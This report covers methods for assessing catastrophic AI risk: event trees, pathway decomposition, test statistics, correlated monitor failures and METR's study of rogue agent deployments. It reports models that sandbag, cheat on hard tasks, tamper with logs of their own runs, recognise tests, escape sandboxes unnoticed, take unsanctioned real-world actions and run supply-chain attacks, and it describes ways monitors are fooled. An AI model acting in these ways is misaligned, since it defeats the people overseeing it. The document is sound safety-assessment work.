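An *event tree* runs forwards from one starting event and branches at each safeguard. If the agent submits a change with a backdoor in it, a reviewer may reject the change. If not, monitoring may flag it before release. If that fails, someone may still find the backdoor before an attacker does. The four endings are a rejected change, a delayed release, an emergency repair and a break-in. They differ greatly in how much harm they do, which a fault tree with a single top event would not show.

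A *bow-tie diagram* joins a fault tree and an event tree at a central event, such as the backdoor entering the company's code, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. Analysts mark each *barrier*, a safeguard that can stop a harm pathway at one link, on the side where it acts. Limits on the agent's web access belong on the left, and a fast way to withdraw a bad release belongs on the right. If there are no barriers on the right, the company has no plan for limiting harm if prevention fails.

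In *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), analysts treat the organisation as a set of controllers that give instructions and receive feedback, then look for instructions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. Such instructions can lead to a loss even when every component works properly, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains. Carlucci and colleagues modelled three controllers: the company's safety and security staff, a software engineer, and the coding agent, which itself controls the code. One unsafe action they found was an order to shut the agent down that came too late. The safety staff might recognise the danger but have to wait for approval, or the warning might be stuck in a queue. In the backdoor case, the monitor could flag the right change and the company could still ship it. This is a realistic worry because Anthropic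 and OpenAI both described their monitoring of agents as taking place after a session ends.

Carlucci and colleagues chose not to use fault trees, event trees or bow-ties. They argue that these methods trace accidents to failed parts and need a clear trigger, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which studies how ordinary variations in work add up. In their model, the same company policies shape the engineer's work, the agent's permissions, code review and monitoring. Over months, staff may grant exceptions, remove alarms that never seem to catch anything, and keep the same review rules while the volume of code grows. Review and monitoring then weaken together, but the fault tree above has them as two separate conditions and would not show this common cause.

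Their methods also have limits. They worked from public documents, so they could not confirm that any of these problems occurs in practice, and they declined to rank the problems by likelihood. The study of ordinary variation also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls. For a sabotaging agent, it seems best to use trees to lay out the attack and system methods to find how the defences might decay.

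### Pathways in published work

Wisakanto and colleagues divide a pathway into six elements. Their worked example involves an AI system that looks up documents in a knowledge base before it answers.

| Element | In the example |
|---|---|
| Source in the system | It can add outside documents to its knowledge base |
| Hazard close to the source | An attacker supplies a document with false data or hidden instructions |
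| Intermediate step | The system processes the document and stores it |
| How the risk spreads | The system retrieves the corrupted text during a routine query and acts on it |
| Hazard close to the harm | It forwards sensitive data to someone who should not have it |
| Where the harm falls | People's privacy and security, through a breach of confidentiality |

The example traces a complete route but omits the places where existing barriers may succeed or fail, which Touzet and colleagues expect a good scenario to include. A company could screen incoming documents, or require human approval before the system sends data outside. Without knowing about such barriers, an assessor can say that the attack is possible but has little basis for saying how likely it is. The example also shows why an inability argument can't be made for some pathways. The system only needs to be able to forward information,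 which is probably part of its job.

Chin covers more risks in less detail, with one pathway for each of six: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and conflict between states. Each pathway runs from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI tool for biological design, which a malicious person uses to design, produce and release a dangerous agent.

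The format works less well for other risks. The pathway for sudden loss of control follows a fictional scenario. Chin says arguments for this risk typically treat catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligent AI, without spelling out the physical steps. In the pathway for conflict between states, the event "could be triggered by any event". Nobody can gather evidence against a link like that, so it adds nothing to an argument for safety. Chin acknowledges that each pathway is one scenario among many, and gives no probabilities.

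Touzet and colleagues found similar gaps across the field. Public scenarios usually concentrate on one area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and rarely cover the whole path from hazard to harm. Most attempts to quantify risk only measure what a model can do, which is just one input to a risk estimate. They recommend building the scenario first and then estimating its steps. Carlucci and colleagues are more doubtful about doing this for loss of control, because there is no established way to break it into measurable steps and no past catastrophe to learn from.

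### Where to cut the chain

An assessor can divide the same pathway in several ways, and the choice affects what people notice.

| Division | Applied to the backdoor | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, propensity, opportunity, evasion of oversight | Can the agent build it, would it try, could it reach code that matters, and would it escape detection for long enough? | How often the agent tries, and how much damage follows |
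| Means, motive, opportunity | Is the agent able to do it, does it have a reason, and does it have the chance? | Oversight, which has no place of its own, and accidents, which need no motive |
| Frequency, probability of success, harm | How many attempts are there in a year, what share succeed, and what does each success cost? | Why attempts succeed or fail, and rare disasters within an average |

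Means, motive and opportunity come from criminal investigation, where the crime has already happened and investigators need to identify who did it. A developer wants to prevent the harm, so it matters a great deal whether someone would notice an attempt in time. The division by frequency suits crimes with many attackers and good records, and SaferAI has used it for cyberattacks. It is harder to apply to an agent's own sabotage, because there are no past attempts on record to estimate a rate from. Multiplying frequency by harm can also make very different risks look the same. For example, ten $1 million incidents a year and a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster both have an expected cost of $10 million a year.

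The size of the links matters as well. Wisakanto and colleagues offer a simplified formula with three factors:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The last factor covers everything from the attacker's access to the victim's defences, and two people can agree on its value for opposite reasons. In the backdoor example, an assessment could merge opportunity and evasion into one link, the chance that an attempt leads to harm. One assessor thinks the agent has a 50% chance of reaching code that matters and a 20% chance of escaping detection if it does. Another thinks it has only a 10% chance of reaching such code but would certainly escape detection. Both therefore enter 10%. If the company then gives the agent access to all its code, the first assessor's figure rises to 20% and the second's to 100%. If they had estimated the two links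 separately, they would have discovered their disagreement before the company made that decision.

Links can also be too small. Suppose an assessor replaces "the backdoor escapes detection" with ten steps, such as whether the reviewer skips the file, overlooks the relevant line or misunderstands what it does. The probability of each step must assume that all the earlier ones went the agent's way, which ordinary tests don't measure. The product is about 35% if the assessor gives every step 90%, and about 11% if every step gets 80%. Hardly anyone could justify choosing one of those guesses over the other, but the choice changes the result by a factor of three.

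Toxicologists handle this by choosing a small number of events that laboratories can measure. An AI assessor could similarly split a link only when different evidence bears on each part, a different barrier could stop each part, or people disagree about only one part. By that standard, opportunity and evasion should stay separate, because access logs provide evidence about opportunity and tests of the reviewers provide evidence about evasion.

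### Pathways that nobody listed

The main weakness of the whole approach is that the list may be incomplete. Even if a developer has examined every listed pathway thoroughly, the total risk has another part:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm by a listed pathway) + P(harm by an unlisted pathway)

Testing whether an agent can write a backdoor may reduce the first term, but it provides almost no evidence about the second. The number of pathways listed, such as the eight Anthropic has worked with, also doesn't indicate how many are missing. Assessors naturally think first of pathways that others have already written about.

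Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm, so they propose a structured sample. Assessors work through a catalogue of system features and areas of society, including ones they might otherwise have ignored, and trade detail on each pathway for wider coverage. This should help them find risks that someone else already understands, but it can do less to reveal risks that nobody has imagined. Their accompanying tool was an early version in its first user tests, and they left the question of how well it covers the possible hazards to later studies.

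Few safety tests look for unfamiliar risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examined 210 standard tests of AI safety. Only five covered risks that were known in theory but that people were not looking for in practice, and only two covered wholly unforeseen risks. It is hard to write a fixed test for a risk nobody has thought of. An alternative is open-ended red teaming, in which people probe a model for new dangers without a set list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 0% for identifying unknown risks because it included no such red teaming, by either its own staff or outsiders.

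Writing a safety case can make people more likely to overlook routes to harm. Touzet and colleagues point out that someone writing a safety case looks for the smallest set of evidence that credibly supports a claim of safety, and so has little reason to map every route. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned in 2011 that a persuasive argument can stop people from looking for failures it does not mention. Leveson thought safety case writers would do better to try to show that the system is unsafe. Clymer and colleagues similarly suggested that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases.

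Feakins and colleagues propose restoring the work that normally comes before a safety argument. In established industries, engineers first define the system and identify its hazards, then try to remove each hazard or reduce its risk. They keep a running record, called a *hazard log*, of each hazard and what the organisation is doing about it. Some risk always remains, and a named "risk owner" must either accept it or pay to reduce it further. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases give too little attention to this process, and that developers have not settled which hazards belong in a case or who should decide. However, they credit developers with publishing test results and safety documents that could supply much of the material for a log.

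Keeping a log would not be enough to find unlisted pathways, though. Feakins and colleagues' example safety case covers only two hazards: a model that hides its real aims from its developers, and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. They chose these as illustrations, so the example does not show how a developer would know when its list was long enough.

The most direct check is to have a second team draw up its own list before it studies the first. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends this to outside reviewers, who should then assess what any differences mean for the case. Google DeepMind's argument rested on the theory that an AI model can cause severe harm only if it has both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and stealth. The reviewers looked for pathways that did not require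 these abilities. They described "precursor pathways", in which today's model weakens the company's safety systems and a later model exploits the weakness. The current model could do this without stealth if staff rely on it too much, so evidence that it is bad at hiding its actions would not rule this out.

Two lists can even give a rough estimate of how many pathways are missing. Ecologists use the same idea to count animals: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked animals turn up in the next. If two teams find n₁ and n₂ pathways, with m in common, the estimated total is

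n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one team lists 12 pathways and the other lists 10. If 8 pathways appear on both lists, the estimated total is 15, of which the teams have found 14. If only 4 appear on both, the estimated total is 30, of which they have found 18.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every pathway is equally easy to find, neither of which is likely. Both teams will probably have read the same papers, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimated total too low. A large overlap is therefore only weak evidence that few pathways are missing, but a small one is strong evidence that many are, provided that the teams have described their pathways at the same level of detail. Matching the level of detail takes some care, because Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different lists from the same sources. They also used a language model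 to suggest scenarios, and caution that this can skew which ones people consider. If two teams ask the same model for ideas, they may well leave out the same pathways.

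## Weighing the evidence for a single link

Once assessors have listed the pathways, they need evidence about each link. Different links need different kinds of evidence, and each kind has a typical way of misleading people.

| Link | Usual evidence | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tests on hard tasks | A low score may reflect poor testing, or a model that failed on purpose |
| Propensity | Behavioural audits, training records, incidents | The model may act differently outside tests, and people record only the incidents they notice |
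| Opportunity | Permission settings, access records, activity logs | Records can be incomplete, out of date or open to tampering |
| Evasion of oversight | Trials in which people or models try to get past the monitors | The trial attempts may be clumsier than real ones |

Capability tests are most informative when the model succeeds. A coding agent that builds a working backdoor clearly has the ability, whereas one that fails may have had poor tools or too little time. Even successes need checking, because models sometimes cheat. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a monitor to look for cheating in its capability tests, and treats the monitor's count as a lower bound because it may miss some cases. In one test that UK AISI had mistakenly made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. That run is useless as a measure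 of skill, but it is good evidence about propensity. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The main tool for assessing propensity is the *behavioural audit*, in which testers put a model through many invented situations and look for harmful or dishonest conduct. Real incidents are rarer but harder to dismiss. In July 2026, UK AISI asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the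 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Most incident reports don't count the occasions when nothing went wrong, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. This one gives a rate of 21%, but only for one hacking exercise, not for ordinary office work.

Evidence about opportunity looks the most solid because a company can check which files an agent may open, though permissions change and an agent may reach a file indirectly through a tool with wider access. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that companies should treat an agent's transcripts and outputs as untrusted, because logs help only if the agent can't interfere with them. So far this has mattered little in practice. Rein notes that agents still seem fairly bad at concealment and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence.

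Oversight is the newest subject of testing. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Developers can easily limit their tests to whether a monitor recognises bad behaviour when it sees some. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that developers should also have to show that monitors run everywhere the company uses its agents, and that the monitors can be trusted. Trust is a concern because developers often build monitors from their own internal models.

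### Validity, robustness and transfer

An assessor can ask of any test whether it measures the right thing, whether its result is robust, and whether that result carries over to deployment.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines *validity* as how well a tool "actually measures what it claims to measure". A test can be valid for one link and useless for another. In September 2026, UK AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack software that other people's programs depend on when instructed only to complete a security exercise. The model did so in 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated the outside world, so nothing real was at risk, and that the testers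 turned off the filters that normally block such activity. The 29.2% is therefore a reasonable measure of how often the model attempts these attacks in this setting, but not of the chance of a completed attack, which also depends on the filters.

A result is *robust* if it survives reasonable changes to the test, such as new wording, different tools or another scorer, and many results don't. Song and colleagues point out that tests of AI systems' values can give very different results depending on simple features of the design. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* that one retired monitor in a UK AISI study missed between 0.2% and 23% of sabotage attempts, depending on how the researchers had prepared them.

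*Transfer* is the hardest of the three to establish, because the assessor has to predict how the model will behave in untested conditions. Users bring longer tasks, messier files and tools that didn't exist when the tests ran. Song and colleagues say that benchmarks fail to capture such complexity, and they regard this as a main obstacle to standard tests.

Bad behaviour in a test may also not transfer to real situations, since the model may not have thought anyone would get hurt. To investigate this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results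 in other companies' models, and they recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Suppose the company with the coding agent orders it to hide backdoors in 50 practice programs, and its reviewers catch 48. The test has some validity because the backdoors are deliberate, unlike the ordinary bugs mentioned earlier. The result is robust if other reviewers, or an agent with more time to prepare, would produce a similar figure. Transfer looks doubtful if the reviewers knew they were being tested or if the practice programs were much shorter than the company's real code. An assessor might still use the result, but wouldn't put the 4% miss rate into the calculation unadjusted.

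### How far a result should move the estimate

Suppose a test does measure the right thing. How much should a pass reassure anyone? That depends on how often a dangerous model would have passed too. The *likelihood ratio* captures this: it is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the claim that a model is dangerous, the rule for updating is

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | dangerous) / P(result | safe)

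Suppose assessors think a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19. The invented figures below compare a weak test with a strong one. Safe models pass either test 90% of the time.

| | Weak test | Sharp test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 60% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 0.67 | 0.056 |
| Chance the model is dangerous after a pass | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Chance the model is dangerous after a fail | 17% | 33% |

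If 500 of 10,000 such models are dangerous, 8,550 safe models and 300 dangerous ones pass the weak test, so 3.4% of the 8,850 that pass are dangerous. Only 25 dangerous models pass the sharp test, making up 0.3% of those that pass. The two tests may look identical from the outside, because both have sensible questions and both give the developer a pass to report, but passing the weak test lowers the estimated chance that a model is dangerous only from 5% to 3.4%.

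How strongly a pass counts as evidence of safety depends on how often dangerous models also pass, which is usually the figure assessors know least about. They can run a test on plenty of models that seem harmless but, unlike toxicologists, they have no reference set of dangerous ones. A developer that reports a pass without estimating this figure therefore hasn't shown how strong the evidence is.

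Passing many tests can make up for the weakness of each, but only if the tests don't fail together the way the skin allergy tests do. Ten independent passes on tests as weak as the one in the table would multiply the odds of danger by 0.67 ten times, lowering the chance of danger to about 0.09%. If the same trait lets a dangerous model pass all ten, the ten passes are little more evidence of safety than one.

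The same reasoning applies when a company finds no sign of sabotage by its agents. How much the company learns from this depends on how likely it was to notice sabotage. It has learned a lot if it would have caught 90% of sabotage, but almost nothing if it keeps few logs.

### What a run of clean results shows

Testers often report that a model never misbehaved in some number of trials. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 trials and a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. Therefore, 300 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. The "rule of three" approximates this upper limit as 3/n.

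A busy coding agent may carry out 10,000 tasks in a few weeks, so a failure rate at the 1% limit would mean 100 failures. The real rate could be much lower, but a model that fails once in a thousand tasks would still have a 74% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, and would then fail about ten times in those 10,000 tasks. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. Repeated trials alone can't show that a catastrophic action is rare enough, which is one reason for assessors to look at several links.

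The assumption that trials are independent may also be wrong. Testers who run the same ten scenarios 30 times each have 300 results, but if the model always responds to a given scenario in the same way, they effectively have only ten. The upper limit is then about 26%. The limit also applies only to situations like those in the trials. If a model misbehaves only when it finds a password, trials without one won't reveal the misbehavior, however many are run.

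### Models that notice the test

All of this arithmetic assumes that the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, which may not hold if the model can tell that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). When no dangerous model recognises the sharp test, only 5% of them pass it, and the chance of danger after a pass is 0.3%. If one in ten dangerous models recognises the test and then behaves as well as a safe model does, that chance rises to 0.8%. If half do, it is 2.7%. If all of them do, it is 5%, the same as the assessors' estimate before the test.

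AI models now commonly recognise when they are being evaluated. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports this figure, as does *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), which gives more technical detail. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) covers many of the same results. Google's Gemini 4 Argon even noted in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning. Neo Research also found the ability to recognise tests in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as Constantin reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

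A model can suspect it is being tested without acting differently as a result. Anthropic tried to distinguish suspicion from its effect on behaviour by examining the model's internal activity during its behavioural audits. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The objection is fair, because without knowing the size of the change, nobody can work out how often a dangerous version of the model would have passed.

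Better test results can also be ambiguous. Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they had tested, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. Both explanations predict better test results, so those results can't show which is right. Finding out would require comparing how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real with how it behaves when it believes it is being tested.

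#### Sandbagging

A model that recognises a capability test could also fail it deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that by late 2025 UK AISI had found that models could sandbag when testers told them to, but had no evidence of models doing so spontaneously. That is now out of date, because OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had covertly done worse work on some safety research. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's inability argument also had to consider sandbagging.

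#### What monitors can still see

Developers have had one good way to check for both problems, which is to read the model's written reasoning. Current models usually work through hard tasks in writing, so a monitor or a person can see whether the model suspected a test or planned to fail it. The check is weaker if a model can do the thinking without writing it down. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote no working and still solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers ask them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

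UK AISI also tested how often models could leave a simulated *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what they can reach, without alerting a monitor that saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded unnoticed, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model tested was a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs. If it tried in all the remaining runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs overall. The 45% is the relevant figure for the evasion link, because that link assumes an attempt. The refusals are evidence about propensity, so an assessor who used the 16% for evasion and then multiplied by a low propensity would count them twice.

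As in the backdoor example, evaluation awareness is a common cause of error in capability tests and behavioural audits. A similar problem affects evidence about oversight. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. Logs and incident records may also be less complete than they look. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own runs, although their reasoning remained transparent in these cases and METR found no evidence that any agent had managed to alter that reasoning.

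The findings also have limits. UK AISI tested whether models could omit reasoning on request, and had no figures for how often they do so in ordinary use. Monitors caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it is worried about the direction of change. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes the institute's May 2026 forecast of how oversight might weaken, which drew on 25 expert interviews. Seven months later, Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected.

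### METR's study of four companies

In early 2026 METR tried to weigh all these kinds of evidence together for agents already working inside AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers 16 February to 16 March at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four.

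The harm was a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one, and how well the deployment would withstand attempts to find it and shut it down. METR's "means" corresponds to capability and its "motive" to propensity. Its "opportunity" covers both access and oversight, because it depends on whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards.

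#### Means

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) draws on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own accounts of what their agents did. It describes agents as strong wherever progress is easy to check. In one benchmark they had to recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, and they completed some that would take a person weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a METR researcher described 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for defeating Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling the two kinds apart.

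This evidence is useful because it bears directly on the ability in question, but with only 32 items, a score of about half is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from roughly one third to two thirds. Treating the score as a measure of ability also assumes that the models were trying. However, models showed the weakness in other settings. An agent with $5,000 and four days of internet access earned nothing in four runs, and agents attempting sabotage made obvious mistakes that drew the monitors' attention.

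#### Motive

To assess motive, METR relied mostly on real conduct and put little weight on propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations. The advocacy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* recounts that METR collected 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their task, deceived someone, or both. One agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then made its own answer look less precise to avoid suspicion. On the hardest tasks, 16% of apparently successful runs involved cheating. On a hard enough version of one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

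The 44 incidents came from company documents, private reports to METR and METR's own tests, so the count depends on what companies looked for and chose to share, and it can't be converted into a rate. The cheating figures are rates, but they apply to very hard tasks, and companies report much less cheating overall. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceive or overreach to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious steps to gain long-term power. The most likely motive for a rogue deployment was therefore a mundane one, such as completing an assignment. For example, an agent that runs out of computing power might take more.

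#### Opportunity

Agents often had similar permissions to the employees they worked for, and METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of the agents' actions. Some barriers were firm. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve any access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied.

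The most direct evidence came from Rein, who spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model. Rein was able to disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still found the result somewhat reassuring, because Rein planned the attacks in private notes, while a model has to do most of its planning in reasoning that monitors can read. METR thought the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they could have read the notes. Rein also estimated that a hostile model would need to take so many actions that the company would notice within days, or weeks at most.

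Both points are good reasons to think the evasion link was weak in March 2026, but they may not last. The reassurance about private notes assumes that models need written reasoning for anything difficult, an assumption METR supported with tests on four benchmarks. UK AISI's December results suggest that the amount of work a model can do without written reasoning has grown considerably, although 40 minutes of mathematics is still far less than a sustained campaign against a company's defences.

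#### Conclusion and limits

METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected this to change substantially within months. 80,000 Hours omits "plausibly" and reports that models now "have" the means, motive and opportunity, which is a stronger claim than METR's. METR did not estimate the probability of an attempt, so an assessor who wanted a figure for the propensity link would have to supply one.

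METR disclosed the limits of its report, which it called a pilot. Companies could redact non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it acknowledged that the need for good relations with the companies had influenced its judgement. Any company could also have withdrawn without the public learning that it had taken part, and a company with alarming findings would have had the most reason to do so. METR still stands by its conclusions, and it did not need the companies' approval to publish the report.

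Only Anthropic had let a METR researcher attack its monitoring from the inside, so the report included no comparable test of the other three companies. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that a pilot exercise at OpenAI in October 2026 also uncovered several new vulnerabilities, so more than one company evidently has gaps of this kind.

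## Combining the links into one estimate of risk

METR did not quantify the risk of a rogue deployment. A company that wants to do so has to combine its estimates for the separate links. In the backdoor example, multiplying the four invented figures of 0.3, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.2 gave a risk of 0.15%. That answer is correct only under conditions that real assessments often fail to meet, and most of the common mistakes make the risk look smaller than it is.

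### Each figure must assume the earlier links

In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, an introduction to engineering risk analysis, Paté-Cornell (2025) calls the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities "essential to all computations of the chances of scenarios". The rule accounts for any dependence between the links, but only if each probability is estimated assuming that the earlier links hold.

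Suppose the company asks ten models to sneak backdoors past its reviewers. Only one of the ten can build a working backdoor, and it escapes detection in 20% of its attempts. The reviewers catch the other nine every time. Averaged over all ten models, the escape rate is 2%, and an assessor who enters that average gets

0.3 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.00015

This is 0.015%, a tenth of the earlier figure. The 2% correctly describes the ten models, but nine of them could never have reached the last link, so the calculation should use only the 20%.

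Conditioning can also lower a figure. If the company watches an agent most closely when it works on important code, an agent with access to that code is more likely to be caught than agents in general. An assessor can put the links in whatever order best fits the evidence. For example, a trial in which a skilled agent attacks the monitors directly measures the chance of evasion given ability and an attempt.

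### When nobody knows how the links depend on each other

Now suppose that four teams each estimate the unconditional probability of one link, without assuming anything about the others. They get the same figures as before. The agent is capable in 30% of cases, tries in 5%, has access in 50%, and could escape detection in 20%. Multiplying these still gives 0.15%, but that is correct only if the links are independent.

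The mathematician Maurice Fréchet worked out how far the combined probability could move if the links are not independent. The four links can't all hold more often than the rarest one does, so the risk is at most 5%. Among 10,000 companies, the risk would reach 5% if the 500 whose agents try sabotage were all among the 3,000 with capable agents, the 5,000 where the agent has access, and the 2,000 where it could escape detection.

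For the lower limit, consider how the chain can break. The chance that at least one link fails is no more than the sum of the separate chances of failure, which is 0.7 + 0.95 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.95. Subtracting that from 1 gives a negative number, so the lower limit is zero. The risk really could be zero, because all 500 agents that try might be among the 7,000 that can't build a backdoor. In general, for n links with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the *Fréchet bounds* are

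max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

A range from 0 to 5% is too wide to support most decisions, but one conditional estimate narrows it a lot. If the company knows that agents able to build a backdoor try to do so 5% of the time, the first two links both hold in 1.5% of cases, so the total risk can't exceed 1.5%.

Dependence matters much less when every probability is close to 1. Suppose an argument for safety needs four claims and the company is 99% sure of each. The chance that all four are true is 96.1% if they are independent and at least 96% whatever the dependence. The second figure comes from adding the four doubts of 1% and subtracting the total from 100%, a method Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call the "sum of doubts" in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*.

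Adding a link to a path to harm lowers its estimated risk, but a safety argument becomes less secure with each extra claim it depends on. If an argument needs 20 claims to be true and we are 99% confident in each, our confidence in all of them together is only guaranteed to be at least 80%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined part of a safety case about cyber misuse that had this structure, and conjectured that developers would find it very hard to be confident enough in the individual claims, especially those about the future.

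### One cause behind several failures

Companies often respond to a weak monitor by adding more monitors. Suppose the company in the example has three, and there is a 10% chance that the agent is very good at disguising its work but did not show this in testing. Each monitor misses 90% of attempts by an agent with this hidden ability and 10% of attempts by an agent without it. For either kind of agent, the monitors make their mistakes independently.

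| | Chance | All three monitors miss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden ability | 10% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% | 7.29% |
| No hidden ability | 90% | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Total | | | 7.4% |

An assessor who didn't know about the hidden ability would see only that each monitor misses 18% of attempts on average (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). Multiplying the three monitors' miss rates together gives 0.6%, less than a tenth of the true 7.4%. Using 0.6% for the evasion link makes the risk of a successful backdoor appear to be 0.004%, when it is actually 0.055%.

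Adding more monitors of the same kind barely helps. Even with ten, 3.5% of attempts get past all of them, although the figure would be about one in 28 million if the monitors failed independently. It works much better to replace one of the original three with a monitor that the hidden ability does not affect. Even if the new monitor also misses 18% of attempts, the chance that all three miss an attempt falls from 7.4% to 1.6%. Paté-Cornell likewise advises that backup systems in engineering should fail as independently as possible. An earthquake, for instance, shakes every part of a building at once, so an analyst has to include it explicitly.

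The 10% must also be conditional on the earlier links. Agents that attempt sabotage may well be more likely to have hidden abilities than agents in general. If 30% of them do, all three monitors miss 22% of the time.

### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram that shows such dependence. Each uncertain fact is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another that directly depends on it. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. In the monitoring example, arrows run from the hidden ability to each of the three monitors. This network needs seven probabilities, one for the hidden ability and two for each monitor. Without the diagram, an assessor would need 15 to cover every combination of the four yes-or-no facts.

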